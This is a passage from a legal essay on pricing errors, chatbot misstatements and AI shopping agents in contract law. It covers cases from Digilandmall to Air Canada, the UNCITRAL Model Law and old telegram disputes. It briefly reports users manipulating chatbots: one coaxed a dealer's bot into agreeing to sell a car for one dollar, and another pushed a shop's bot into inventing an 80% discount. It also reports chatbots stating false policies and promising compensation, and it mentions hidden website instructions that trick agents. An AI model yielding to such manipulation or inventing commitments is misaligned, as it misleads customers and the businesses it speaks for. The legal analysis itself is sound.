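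Rajah JC's approach fits this reasoning. He said that a reasonable person who saw an absurdly low price would look for an explanation, such as a fault in the goods or a spectacular promotion. Neither explained the S$66 price. The seller's websites marked promotions with a "P" in a yellow circle, and the printer had none. Every other product had a full description, while the printer had only the number 55 in place of one.

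A loss leader is harder to tell from a mistake, because the shop deliberately sells it below cost to attract customers. Its quantity limit is often the best clue. A shop that sells ten £400 televisions for £40 each gives up £3,600, which it may accept as the cost of publicity. If it accepted a thousand orders, it would give up £360,000. But the lack of a limit is only weak evidence of a mistake by itself, since Digilandmall set no limits on anything it sold.

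Airfares may be the hardest case, because the same seat can have several very different prices in a week. On New Year's Day 2019, Cathay Pacific sold business-class return tickets from Vietnam to North America for about US$675, when they normally cost many thousands of dollars. The airline admitted the mistake but honoured the tickets. A traveller who books such a fare may think that it is an error and that the airline may honour it anyway. Chwee had a similar hope when he wrote to his friends, but it did not help him in court, because hoping that a seller will honour a mistake is different from believing that the seller intended the price.

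How someone finds a fare can also show what he knew. In 2015 a currency error let people book first-class transatlantic seats with United Airlines for under $100 if they used its Danish website and gave Denmark as their billing country. Few people living elsewhere would do that by accident. The US Department of Transportation did not make United honour the tickets. Later that year the department announced that it would let airlines cancel mistaken fares generally if they refunded the ticket and reimbursed expenses the passenger had incurred in reliance on it, such as a non-refundable hotel booking.

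The quantity ordered is also useful evidence of whether a buyer knew the price was a mistake. Rajah JC suggested that a person who buys a product for his own use might not be guilty of snapping up a mistake. A buyer who orders a hundred cheap printers has probably thought about why they are so cheap, while a buyer who orders one may simply need a printer. But a person who buys a single printer after reading that the price is wrong knows as much as Chwee did, and under the rule for mistakes about terms should not be able to keep the bargain.

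### What sellers write into their terms

Because it is hard to predict which pricing errors will count as obvious, sellers try to protect themselves through their terms. The simplest way is to treat the listing as an invitation to order, which leaves the seller free to refuse any order. Shops have long done this with goods on their shelves, partly because they might otherwise have to sell more than they have in stock. Rajah JC thought an online listing was in principle no different from a newspaper advertisement, but he warned that a web merchant who worded it carelessly could be taken to offer an unlimited supply.

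This protection ends when the shop accepts, and automated systems accept quickly. Many sellers therefore say that their first email only acknowledges the order and that the contract forms when they dispatch the goods. If Digilandmall had done this, it could have refused the orders without having to prove what the buyers knew. But until dispatch, the customer can't be sure of getting the goods. The delay also doesn't help much with software or gift vouchers that the shop delivers immediately.

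A seller can also reserve the right to cancel a contract after it forms. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a cryptocurrency platform reversed trades made at about 250 times the market rate, relying on a risk statement on its website that said it might cancel a transaction based on an "aberrant value". The platform argued that posting this statement had added a term to its agreement with users, but the Singapore Court of Appeal found no term that allowed it to cancel the trades.

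Consumers have further protection, as the High Court of Justice's *Corrine Peal Durber v PPB Entertainment Limited* (2025) shows. In October 2020, Durber was playing a game on the gambling site Paddy Power when she won a jackpot and spun a wheel to find out which one. The wheel stopped at the "Monster Jackpot" of £1,097,132.71, but Paddy Power paid her the "Daily Jackpot" of £20,265.14 because the game's random number generator had chosen the smaller prize. The company that hosted the game had accidentally swapped the two jackpots on the wheel seven weeks earlier, and Paddy Power did not discover this until five days after her win.

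Durber had no reason to suspect a mistake, because a player would expect the wheel to stop at the largest prize sometimes. Paddy Power therefore relied on its terms. Clause B1 provided that its server's records prevailed over what the player saw on screen. Clause B2 excluded its liability for "systems or communications errors" and let it cancel the affected plays.

The judge, Ritchie J, awarded Durber the full jackpot without a trial, as BBC News' *Gardener wins case against Paddy Power over £1m prize* reports. According to the law firm Harris Hagan, he read the rules of the game as saying that the wheel on the screen decided the prize. Paddy Power's own terms gave those rules priority over the clauses it was relying on. Another firm's summary, CMS's *What you see is what you get*, gives three further reasons why the clauses failed:

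- Clause B2 did not cover human errors, and a person had swapped the jackpots.
- Both clauses were unusual and onerous, and Paddy Power had not done enough to bring them to Durber's attention, so they never became part of the contract.
- Even if they had, they were too broad and therefore unfair under the Consumer Rights Act 2015.

Hill Dickinson's *Exclusion of liability* describes the judge's comments on the exclusion clauses as obiter, meaning they were not necessary to the decision and do not bind later courts. Travers Smith's *B2C online terms* nevertheless finds implications for consumer contracts well beyond gambling.

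The case suggests that an ordinary shop is safer with a narrow term than a broad one. A narrow term might let the shop cancel an order before dispatch, with a full refund, if the price was so low that the customer should have recognised it as a mistake. Such a term removes little protection that the customer would have had under the law of mistake. A term that lets the shop cancel for any error at any time looks much more like Paddy Power's clauses. It would look even worse if customers remained bound by their own errors, since one test of unfairness is whether a term creates a significant imbalance between the parties' rights.

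### When AI agents find the errors first

News of the S$66 printers spread by word of mouth, and Digilandmall received orders for about 36 printers an hour on average. AI agents that check prices continuously could place as many orders in minutes. A telephone call like the one that alerted the company would then come too late to limit the damage.

AI agents would weaken some of the evidence that courts have used to infer what buyers knew. Rajah JC relied partly on the buyers' haste and on the hour, since people rarely order commercial printers in bulk at three in the morning. An AI agent may order within seconds at any hour, whether the price is right or wrong. He also suggested that when many people order at a mistaken price, a court might infer their knowledge from out-of-character behaviour. If a thousand users have the same shopping software, their simultaneous orders may show only that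 the software works the same way for all of them.

The user's instructions would be better evidence. Suppose one user tells her AI agent to buy an office printer for under S$500, and another tells his to find goods at 90% below their usual price, buy as many as his credit allows and resell them. Both agents buy the S$66 printers while their users are asleep. The second user has not heard of the printers, but he could expect his instruction to turn up pricing errors. A court that looked to his knowledge, as the judges in *Quoine* looked to the programmer's, could count that expectation against him. He would reply that he was looking for clearance sales, and his earlier purchases might show whether that was true.

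The first user has a stronger claim to the bargain, but her agent may have undermined it. The agent probably compared prices to find a good deal, so its log may show that the printer normally costs S$3,854, or even that S$66 was probably a mistake. Rajah JC remarked that internet use leaves unusually intimate evidence of what people were thinking, and the chat log was important evidence against Chwee. If a user never read her AI agent's log, it is less clear that the log shows what she was thinking.

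A seller might argue that the office buyer should have known of the mistake. Rajah JC suggested that when a buyer could discover a mistake with a simple search from the same screen, the buyer might have to prove that he did not know of it. An AI agent can easily run that search on every purchase, which makes ignorance harder to excuse. In Singapore, the Court of Appeal's narrower rule would still give the office buyer some protection, because she neither knew of the mistake nor did anything unconscionable.

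Sellers can prevent many of these disputes by checking prices before publishing them. If Digilandmall's system had required a second person to approve any price cut of more than 80%, the S$66 price would not have appeared. A limit of five printers per customer would have reduced the loss.

Sellers will find it harder to rely on error terms, because *Durber* requires a business to bring an onerous term to the consumer's attention. Durber's lawyers complained that Paddy Power's terms ran to 44 pages of small print. An AI agent can read 44 pages before it places an order, and a seller might argue that this is better notice than most customers get. But the consumer may never see the term or hear of it from her agent. Even if a court accepted notice to the agent as enough, the seller would still have to show that the term was fair.

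## Chatbots that promised too much, and the United Nations rule on unexpected actions

A wrong price on a website is the same for every visitor, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each customer, so the business may not learn of a mistake until somebody asks it to honour the answer. Some of these mistakes are wrong descriptions of what the business already offers, and others are agreements to deals that nobody at the business would have accepted.

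### A refund that the airline did not offer

On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died that day in Ontario, visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, passengers who had already travelled could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the answer linked to a page whose rules allowed no claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back and applied for the reduction. The airline refused, though one of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

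In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia, Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. A claim of this kind requires that someone who owed a duty of care carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that a person who reasonably relied on it suffered a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and he saw no reason why customers should check one part of a website against another.

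A contract claim would have been harder, because Moffatt would have needed to show that the chatbot's description of the airline's supposed policy became a term of the ticket. Air Canada also said that its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, protected it, but it never produced the relevant part. Misrepresentation avoids the question of what the contract included. It also explains why Moffatt did better than the racehorse trainer in *Smith v Hughes*. Both were mistaken about the facts, but Air Canada had caused Moffatt's mistake.

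Damages for misrepresentation put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare, so the loss was the price paid minus the value of the flights. Rivers valued them at the bereavement fare, about C$380 each way before taxes and charges, which gave Moffatt roughly what the chatbot had described. Rivers awarded C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. He made two ten-dollar addition errors, both in the airline's favour, so on his own figures the damages should have been C$670.88.

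The decision does not bind other courts, and it gives little guidance on how careful a business must be. Air Canada offered no information about the nature of its chatbot, so Rivers did not have to decide whether any amount of testing would have been enough.

### A car for one dollar

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, was using a chatbot that ran on ChatGPT to answer customers' questions. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, a user manipulated the chatbot into agreeing with any statement. It then accepted his offer of one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe, which sells for tens of thousands of dollars. "That's a deal, and that's a legally binding offer", it wrote, with "no takesies backsies". Landymore's *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* reports that the chatbot's vendor shut it down on the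 dealer's site.

The user never enforced the deal, and he would almost certainly have failed if he had tried. Hartog could not hold the hide merchants to a price he knew they did not intend. This user likewise could not have believed that the dealer meant to sell him a car for a dollar, since he had arranged for the chatbot to agree. Misrepresentation would not have helped him either, because he had not relied on the answer or lost anything by it.

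Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a Reddit post about a less extreme case at a British shop in February 2026. According to the post, a customer spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to invent a discount and keep raising it. When the discount reached 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code, which the checkout rejected. The customer then placed an order for more than £8,000, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit.

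Hinojosa accepts that the customer's conduct makes this an easier case, but argues that businesses should generally have to honour their chatbots' promises. She would rely on apparent authority, because a business that puts its brand on a chatbot leads customers to believe the chatbot can speak for it. In her view a standard disclaimer should not change this, since the business chose the chatbot and can monitor it, while the customer cannot tell which promises the business has authorised. Her argument is persuasive for ordinary customers, but the objective test already protects someone who asks for a discount and gets 10% off, without treating the chatbot as a legal agent. Apparent authority would not help the 80% customer, because it protects only a reasonable belief, and the checkout had already refused the code.

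### A promise of 100,000 yuan

A Chinese court has since considered a chatbot's promise directly, in what *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) describes as the country's first tort suit over an AI "hallucination". In June 2025 a man named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang corrected it, the app repeated that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it the university's own admissions information, the app acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

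The court dismissed the claim in a ruling announced in December 2025, and neither side appealed. It gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company behind the app:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot be the company's messenger, legal agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model to set or communicate its own intentions.
- Neither general social attitudes nor trade custom made it reasonable to rely on a promise that the model had generated at random.
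- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the model wrote.

The first of these reasons is too broad. Digilandmall's confirmation software was not a person either, yet its emails counted as the shop's acceptances. The second is much better, because Digilandmall had set up its software to accept orders, whereas the company in Hangzhou had not set up its app to promise anyone compensation.

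Liang's negligence claim also failed. The company had displayed warnings about errors on the welcome page, in the user agreement and on the screen where users typed questions. It had also used standard methods to improve accuracy, such as having the model retrieve documents before answering. Liang could not prove any loss, and the court found that the false answer had not affected his application. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) notes that the court would expect more of services in fields such as healthcare and counselling.

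This is consistent with *Moffatt*, although the customer won one case and lost the other. Moffatt asked an airline about its own fares and spent money because of the answer, whereas Liang asked an app about somebody else's campus and already knew that the answer was wrong. The difference in warnings probably matters less, because a warning does not always protect the company that gives it. *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?* (Boyd, 2026) describes a German case in which Google's AI summaries falsely presented two publishers as scams. Google pointed to its notice that AI can make mistakes, but the court still held it liable, and Google plans to appeal. A notice that tells readers to double-check does little to protect the businesses that the false statements are about.

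### Attributing the output to a user

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that works on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template that states can enact with or without changes. In the official guide, UNCITRAL (2025) describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own, so the law has to connect whatever they produce to a person.

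Article 7 covers who an automated system's action is attributed to. The parties to a contract can agree on a procedure for attribution, for example in the rules of a trading platform. If they have not, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". To identify the person with the strongest link to the action, the guide suggests asking who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about the action, and cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

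Under this rule, the eggs count as Geoffrey Fowler's purchase. He used Operator for his shopping, and the eggs were delivered to him. OpenAI had more control over how Operator behaved, but it was not using Operator to buy groceries. Earlier UNCITRAL texts assumed that the parties programmed or ran their own systems, which left the same gap as the American comments on UETA. The Model Law accounts for parties using systems that other companies design and operate. It leaves any claim against those companies to other law, so Fowler could owe the shop for the eggs and still have a complaint against OpenAI.

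The phrase "for that purpose" also helps explain the chatbot cases. Air Canada used its chatbot to tell customers about its fares, and the Chevrolet dealer used one to answer questions about its cars. In the Hangzhou case, Liang, rather than the company, was using the app, to find out about a university. If the app had misdescribed the price of its own subscription, the company's position would be much closer to Air Canada's.

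### When the other side cannot rely on the output

Attribution would be harsh if it settled everything, because a user would be bound by any nonsense that the software produced. Article 8 therefore makes an exception. The other party may not rely on an automated action if two conditions are both met:

- The party to whom the law attributes the action "could not reasonably have expected" it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

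The first condition is objective. According to the UNCITRAL guide, a court should ask what the party could reasonably have expected when the action took place, given the type of transaction, the purpose of the contract and the parties' past dealings. The party's knowledge of the system can also matter. A user who knows that AI agents sometimes exceed their budgets, as in the mobile phone study, could reasonably expect some overspending, but not an order for a hundred phones.

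The second condition is met if the other party knew that the action was unexpected, or if a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. Knowing that AI systems make mistakes in general is not enough, because the condition concerns what a particular party expected of a particular action.

Article 8 covers programming faults, transmission errors, interference by outsiders, and surprising results from systems working as designed. It only prevents the other party from relying on the action, which may mean that there is no contract or that one of its terms does not apply. It does not make the contract void or voidable. If the buyer has already resold the goods, the article stops the buyer from enforcing the original sale but does not determine who owns them.

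The guide excludes input errors, such as a typing slip when ordering from a website. The exclusion makes sense, because software that orders 100 boxes after someone types 100 has done nothing unexpected. Article 14 of the United Nations convention on electronic communications already lets people withdraw some input errors, but only if they made them in messages to the other party's system. A user who types 100 instead of 10 to her own AI agent seems to be covered by neither provision, and would have to rely on the general law of mistake.

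Article 8 is optional and appears in square brackets in the Model Law. The prevailing view during drafting was that existing law could deal with unexpected outputs and that a special rule might interfere with it. Others thought such a rule could help some countries. UNCITRAL normally tries to apply the same contract law to people and machines, but article 8 departs from this, as acknowledged in the guide.

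### Testing the rule on the refund, the car and the cryptocurrency trades

Air Canada could not have used article 8 against Moffatt, because he had no reason to know that the airline's policy differed from the chatbot's description. The airline would probably also have failed the first condition, because a wrong answer is one of the more likely errors when a chatbot handles questions about refunds.

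The one-dollar car clearly meets the second condition, because the user knew that the dealer did not expect to sell at that price. The first condition is less certain, because a dealer who installs a chatbot today has probably heard of the Watsonville Tahoe, and a prankster could argue that the dealer should have expected the trick. The dealer could reply that, under the guide, the condition concerns the particular action, and that foreseeing tricks on a chatbot is different from expecting to sell a car for a dollar.

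This difficulty does not arise under the common law. In the laser printer case, the seller's carelessness did not matter if the buyer knew of the mistake, and a dealer could invoke the same rule. Article 8 also preserves other rules of law, so a dealer who did not meet its first condition could still rely on the law of mistake. Countries that enact Article 8 should keep that option, because without it the best-known failures of AI systems will become the hardest to undo.

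In other ways article 8 is more generous than English law, because it does not separate mistakes about terms from mistaken reasons. The law of mistake did not release Statoil from its first settlement, because its analyst's error about the unloading date was only a reason for asking for too little. If an AI agent had misread the date and made the same offer, the result under article 8 could be different. Dreyfus's negotiator had noticed the error, so Dreyfus could not rely on the offer if Statoil could not reasonably have expected the error. It is hard to see why a company should be bound by its analyst's misreading of a document but not by its software's.

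Article 8 protects the mistaken party less than American or German law does when the other side is innocent. It has no equivalent of the unconscionability rule that released the Lexus dealer in *Donovan*. The German shop that sold the mispriced notebook could withdraw regardless of what the customer knew, but under article 8 it would have to show that the customer knew or should have known of the mistake.

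In *Quoine*, trading software sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the Singapore courts let the sales stand because the seller's programmer had not known of any mistake. Under article 8, the result would depend on when a court judged the seller's knowledge. The buyers could not reasonably have expected to pay that much. The guide specifies when to judge the buyers' expectations, but not when to judge what the seller knew. A trader who saw the price when the trades went through would have known at once that something was wrong. The programmer had written the software months earlier and could have known much less. Article 8 would probably reverse the result only if a court instead considered what the trader would have known. The parties could also agree to override Article 8, so a platform that wants the power to cancel such trades can still write it into its rules.

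### When both sides are machines

Article 8's second condition is about knowledge, and when two AI agents deal with each other, there may be no person on either side with the relevant knowledge. The drafters considered a separate rule on state of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be shown by how the system was designed and the circumstances in which the person used it. They left the rule out because legal systems' requirements differ so much, so judges will have to work out the answer case by case.

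Suppose a wholesaler has sold bearings to a factory for years at about £40 each. One night its AI agent quotes £4, and the factory's AI agent orders 500, its usual quantity. Nobody at either firm sees the messages until morning. The factory did not know of the error, so the wholesaler has to show that a reasonable person in the same situation would have known. But a reasonable person in the factory manager's situation would have been asleep and would not have seen the quote.

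If that settled the matter, article 8 would almost never apply between machines, and its drafters can hardly have wanted that. On a better reading, the test is what a reasonable buyer would have known on seeing the quotation. The factory could object that the Model Law upholds contracts that nobody reviewed, so it should not have to answer for what a review would have revealed. But the law can let a firm buy without reviewing the quotation and still deny it a windfall that it would have recognised on review.

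A court could go further and ask what the factory's AI agent was able to detect. The agent had years of invoices at £40 and could have compared them with the quotation instantly. That test would suit these facts, but it would give firms a reason to buy less capable agents or restrict the records their agents can read. Measuring every firm against a reasonable human buyer avoids that incentive, although it holds firms whose agents are best at spotting errors to a lower standard than those agents could meet.

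A deal can also involve unexpected actions on both sides. If the factory's agent had ordered 50,000 bearings at £4, the factory might not have expected the quantity, just as the wholesaler did not expect the price. Each could then argue that the other should have noticed. If both are right, neither can hold the other to the order.

### From model law to statute

Governments have been slow to turn the newer UNCITRAL texts into law. In September 2025 the Commonwealth adopted a Model Law on Digital Trade to help its members enact them, including the one on automated contracting, but this is another template. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* points out that Canada has adopted none of UNCITRAL's model laws on electronic commerce since the first, which dates from 1996. In May 2026 UNCITRAL's secretariat (2026) outlined a single text to combine them all. The combined text would put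 article 8 next to the rule on input errors, and the outline prints the article without the square brackets.

In 2025 the European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and academics, adopted *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*, which it offers as a model for legislation. The rules cover the effects of using an assistant to make contracts. They also cover the consumer's contract with the company that supplies the assistant, which the Model Law does not cover. A shopper whose assistant buys unwanted eggs may care less whether the purchase is valid than whether the assistant's provider has to pay for them.

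### Terms that businesses can adopt themselves

Businesses can adopt contract terms without waiting for legislation. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026), in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)*, offer terms that two firms could put into a framework agreement or an online platform could put into its rules. The terms were prepared for a joint project of the European Law Institute and UNCITRAL. The 28 May 2026 version is a working draft that the institute has not approved, and its terms would need changes before businesses could use them with consumers.

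The draft gives three alternative definitions of an "unexpected outcome". Suppose a coffee roaster and a chain of cafés agree that their AI agents may trade up to 1,000 kilograms at a time. The chain limits its agent to 200 kilograms and usually orders 100. One night the agent orders 600.

- The first definition covers actions outside the limits or purposes in the contract. The contract allows 1,000 kilograms, so the order is not unexpected.
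- The second covers actions that it was not reasonable for the parties to expect, given the nature of the system and its purposes. Six times the usual order is arguable, since the chain might have been opening new cafés.
- The third covers departures from the limits or objectives that the user set "in accordance with this contract". The order breaks the chain's own limit, so it is probably unexpected, although the roaster may never have seen that limit.

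The third definition is risky for the roaster, but an optional companion term reduces the risk by requiring each side to match its settings to the contract's limits. With that term in place, the chain would have trouble relying on a private limit of 200 kilograms.

The parties then choose among four options for who bears the consequences. The table assumes that the order for 600 kilograms was unexpected.

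| Option | What the chain must do to escape the order | If the chain stays silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Nothing more | The order does not bind it |
| B | Notify the roaster promptly and get its agreement | The order binds it |
| C | Notify the roaster promptly that it rejects the order | The draft sets no consequence |
| D | Notify the roaster promptly that it rejects the order | The order binds it |

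None of these options requires the roaster to have known that anything was wrong, which is a large departure from article 8 and from English law. Under options A, C and D, a roaster that prepared 600 kilograms in good faith could lose the sale, and the draft doesn't compensate it for reliance loss as German law does. Option B protects the roaster best, because the roaster can refuse to release the chain. But two firms can agree to cancel an order without any such term, so option B adds little except a duty to raise the problem quickly.

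Option C also lets the chain keep an unexpected order if it promptly gives notice that it accepts. This could be useful when the agent has made a surprisingly good purchase, but it also lets the chain speculate. If coffee prices rise the morning after the order, the chain can keep the 600 kilograms, and if they fall, it can reject them and buy elsewhere. A shorter deadline for giving notice makes this choice less valuable.

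Option D is probably the best of the four for firms that trade regularly. It lets the chain get out of the order by giving prompt notice, and the roaster can rely on the order once the time for notice has passed. The draft leaves open when that time starts. The chain's agent might place the order at 2 am, the roaster might start work at 6 am, and the chain's manager might not see the order until 9 am. Notice at 9.05 is prompt if time runs from discovery, but perhaps not if it runs from the order, and by then the coffee is already being roasted. The parties should name a deadline, such as one hour before roasting begins. The chain could meet it by having separate software check each order against its limits and send the notice automatically, though the same software could have stopped the order before it went out.

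## Telegrams and a sugar order: garbled, ambiguous and mistaken instructions

In the nineteenth century, telegraph companies sometimes changed merchants' orders in transmission. English and American courts disagreed about whether the altered message bound the sender.

### Three rifles and 800,000 laths

In *Henkel v Pape* (1870), Pape had written to Henkel, a gun dealer, about a possible order of fifty rifles. He later telegraphed for three, but the telegraph clerk sent "the" instead of "three". Henkel assumed that "the" rifles were the fifty they had discussed, and shipped fifty. Pape kept three and refused the rest. The Court of Exchequer held that he owed only for the three, because the clerk had authority to send only the message Pape had written.

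A court in Maine took the opposite view in 1887. Ayer, a lumber dealer in Bangor, telegraphed a buyer in Philadelphia to offer 800,000 laths (thin strips of wood) at "two ten", meaning $2.10 per thousand. Western Union dropped the word "ten". The buyer accepted at once. When the error was discovered through letters, he insisted on paying $2.00. Ayer shipped the laths at that price and sued Western Union for the difference of ten cents per thousand, or $80.

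In *Ayer v. Western Union Telegraph Co*, Western Union argued that Ayer need not have shipped at $2.00 because he had never made that offer. Emery J accepted that any rule would be hard on one innocent party, and he put the loss on the party who had chosen to use the telegraph. The recipient of a telegraphed offer has no say in how it reaches him, and business would suffer if he could not safely act on the words in front of him. The contract was therefore binding at $2.00. Western Union had to pay Ayer the $80 because it did not explain the error and the court presumed that it was at fault.

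The English rule depends on what the sender authorised, while the American rule applies the objective test. Most American courts that faced the question agreed with Maine, though those in Mississippi, Tennessee and Kentucky preferred the English view. The American rule seems better because it leaves the loss with the sender, who can pass it on to the telegraph company. Ayer could sue Western Union on their contract, but a receiver like Henkel usually could not sue the telegraph company. In *Playford v United Kingdom Telegraph Co*, which Parsons discusses in *The Law Of Contracts*, the English judges held that a telegraph company owed its duty of care only to the sender who had contracted with it. An English dealer could therefore have to pay for shipping 47 unwanted rifles even though he had not chosen the telegraph and had nobody to sue.

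Emery protected only an innocent receiver. If the message, the circumstances or the parties' earlier dealings pointed to a probable error, good faith might require the receiver to investigate before acting. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* gives an example that would test this limit today. An AI agent is supposed to send its user to a conference in Paris, Texas, but books a hotel in Paris, France, and leaves the hotel a note saying that she is coming for the conference in Texas. A hotel that read the note would have good reason to ask whether the booking was a mistake.

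Emery's rule also excluded forged telegrams, because the supposed sender had not used the telegraph at all. It is less clear how the rule would apply when a hostile website uses hidden instructions to trick an AI agent into buying something. Unless the seller had some reason for suspicion, the user would probably have to bear the loss, because she chose the agent even though someone else chose the purchase.

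### Paying extra for accuracy

Ayer had written his message on a form that limited Western Union's liability. A sender could pay half the regular rate extra to have a message "repeated", meaning that the receiving office telegraphed it back for comparison. Otherwise, the company would refund only its fee, even if its staff had been negligent. Emery held this term void as against public policy. Telegraph companies held valuable public franchises, they alone controlled their staff and instruments, and they had already taken payment for sending the message correctly. He saw no reason for them to charge again for guarding against their own carelessness.

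Many courts disagreed. The English Court of Common Pleas had upheld a similar term as reasonable in *MacAndrew and Others v The Electric Telegraph Company* (1855). In 1882 a US Circuit Court told a jury that customers who had not asked for repetition could recover only the cost of sending, unless the company had been grossly negligent or acted wilfully. In 1894 the US Supreme Court applied such a term to a Philadelphia wool dealer who had wired his buying agent the code word "bay", meaning "I have bought". The word arrived as "buy", and the agent bought some 300,000 pounds of wool. The dealer lost more than $20,000, but the Court let him recover only the price of the telegram.

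The customers eventually lost this argument for messages between American states. Ethridge J, in *Warren-Godwin Lumber Co. v. Postal Telegraph-Cable Co* (1917), awarded a Mississippi lumber company $125.28 after its offer at "twenty-two dollars" reached Ohio as "twenty". The US Supreme Court reversed in 1919, holding that a federal statute of 1910 had taken the matter away from the states and that the limit was valid.

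In Britain, the Post Office ran the inland telegraphs from 1870, and senders fared little better. UK Parliament's *Telegraphic Blunders* records that in 1894 an MP asked about a mistake that had cost a Wrexham firm 12 shillings to correct with a second cable. He asked who was responsible if the Post Office was not, and the Postmaster General expressed his regret.

The best argument for the limit is that only the sender knew how much depended on the message. If repetition cost 25 cents and would catch any error, it was worth buying for Ayer, with $80 at stake, when the risk of such an error was above 1 in 320, and for the wool dealer, with $20,000 at stake, when it was above 1 in 80,000. A clerk who handled both telegrams could not tell which had more at stake, especially when one was in code. Letting senders choose meant that the important messages got the extra check. But a sender who declined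 the check still expected ordinary care, and a company that owed only a refund had less reason to be careful.

### Clerks copy, AI agents interpret

Providers of AI agents also use disclaimers and extra checks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes contract terms that disclaim responsibility for purchases, along with confirmation prompts, alerts and limits on purchase size. It adds that a term putting all the responsibility on users may be unconscionable and therefore unenforceable.

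Emery's main reason for binding the sender applies well to AI agents, because the user chooses to shop through one and the shop has no say in it. Another American rule is even closer to the usual case, in which the error arises between the user and her agent. The treatise section *Offer Made Under Mistake As To Quality Or Characteristic* considers a principal whose garbled telegram leads his legal agent to make a different contract from the one he wanted. The contract binds the principal if the other side did not know of the error.

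The reasoning in *Henkel* is harder to apply to AI agents. Pape had given the clerk the exact words to send, so the clerk had no authority to send anything else. Most users give an AI agent a goal and leave it to write the order. A user who asks for "some cheap printer paper" has supplied no wording to compare with the order the agent sent. She could rely on *Henkel* only if she had asked the agent to pass on an exact order, such as ten boxes of a particular product code, and it had sent an order for a hundred.

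The same difference affects what she can prove against the provider. Ayer could compare two short texts and show that a word was missing. If the instruction to an AI agent was exact, a court could reasonably do what Emery did and presume fault unless the provider explained the error. If the instruction was loose, the provider will reply that its software's reading was sensible, and the user will have to show why it was not.

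The argument for limiting liability is weaker for AI providers than it was for telegraph companies. An AI agent can read the order and distinguish an £8 purchase from an £8,000 one, and its provider can make it check the expensive one at almost no cost. But Emery struck down the limit on the ground that telegraph companies were close to public servants, which does not obviously apply to software companies. A court that wanted to reach his result would more likely rely on unconscionability or consumer protection law.

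A confirmation prompt is also a better check than the repeated telegram. Comparing the two texts at the telegraph office would catch a clerk's error, but not a wrong price written by the sender. A prompt goes to the user, who can spot her own mistake as well as the agent's. But it works only if she pays attention. Williston, in *The Law Of Contracts*, cites an Illinois case about a man who offered a mare for $165. The buyer heard $65 and rightly asked, "Did I understand you $65?" The seller misheard the question and said yes. The court found that there was no contract.

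### 500 tons of sugar

The sugar order in *Ireland v Livingston* (1872) reached the House of Lords because the instruction itself was unclear. Livingston, a merchant in Liverpool, wrote to commission agents in Mauritius asking them to buy and ship him 500 tons of sugar, up to a maximum price. He added that 50 tons more or less did not matter if it helped them get a suitable vessel. The agents could find only about 400 tons within that price, and they sent it in one ship while they looked for the rest. Livingston refused the sugar. He said he had ordered a single cargo of 450 to 550 tons, while the agents had read the letter as allowing them to ship the sugar in several lots as they bought it.

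Before the House of Lords decided for the agents, judges had disagreed about what the letter meant, which suggests that both readings were possible. If a principal gives an order with two possible meanings and the legal agent honestly acts on one, the principal cannot reject the result because he meant the other. The person who writes the order can most easily make it clear.

The agents had little choice but to pick a reading, because a letter to Liverpool and the reply would have taken months and the sugar might have been sold to someone else. Later English judges have made the protection depend on such circumstances. In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), Robert Goff LJ said that anyone relying on his own reading of an unclear document must have acted reasonably. If the ambiguity is obvious on the face of the instruction and there is time, it may be right to ask the principal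 before acting, especially with modern communications.

Suppose a user asks her AI agent to book "the 7 o'clock train to Leeds on Monday", and trains leave at both 7 am and 7 pm. If her calendar shows a meeting in Leeds at 10 am, the agent can reasonably book the morning train. If the calendar is empty, the ambiguity is obvious and a question takes a few seconds to answer. If the agent guessed anyway, its provider would have a weak defence under *Ireland*, unless the last seats were about to sell out and the user could not be reached.

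A legal agent has more freedom when an instruction leaves out a detail than when it has two conflicting meanings. Riedl and Desai add a 10 am deadline to their example of the overnight parcel with a $100 limit. The postal service charges $75 and UPS $95. An agent who has heard of recent problems with the post would probably have authority to pay the extra $20 for UPS, because that is a reasonable way to carry out the task. They also point out that events can change which choice is reasonable. "Buy eggs at the best price" becomes much harder to follow during an outbreak of bird flu, when the best price may be more than the user would want to pay.

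Unclear words between the two sides of a sale can instead prevent a contract from forming. In *Falck v Williams* (1900), the parties negotiated in code, and one of them sent an unpunctuated telegram whose meaning depended on whether a certain word belonged with the words before or after it. The judges saw no reason to prefer either reading, so there was no contract. Williston objects that the sender was at fault for saving a few shillings on the message, and that the other side should have been able to hold him to its reasonable reading.

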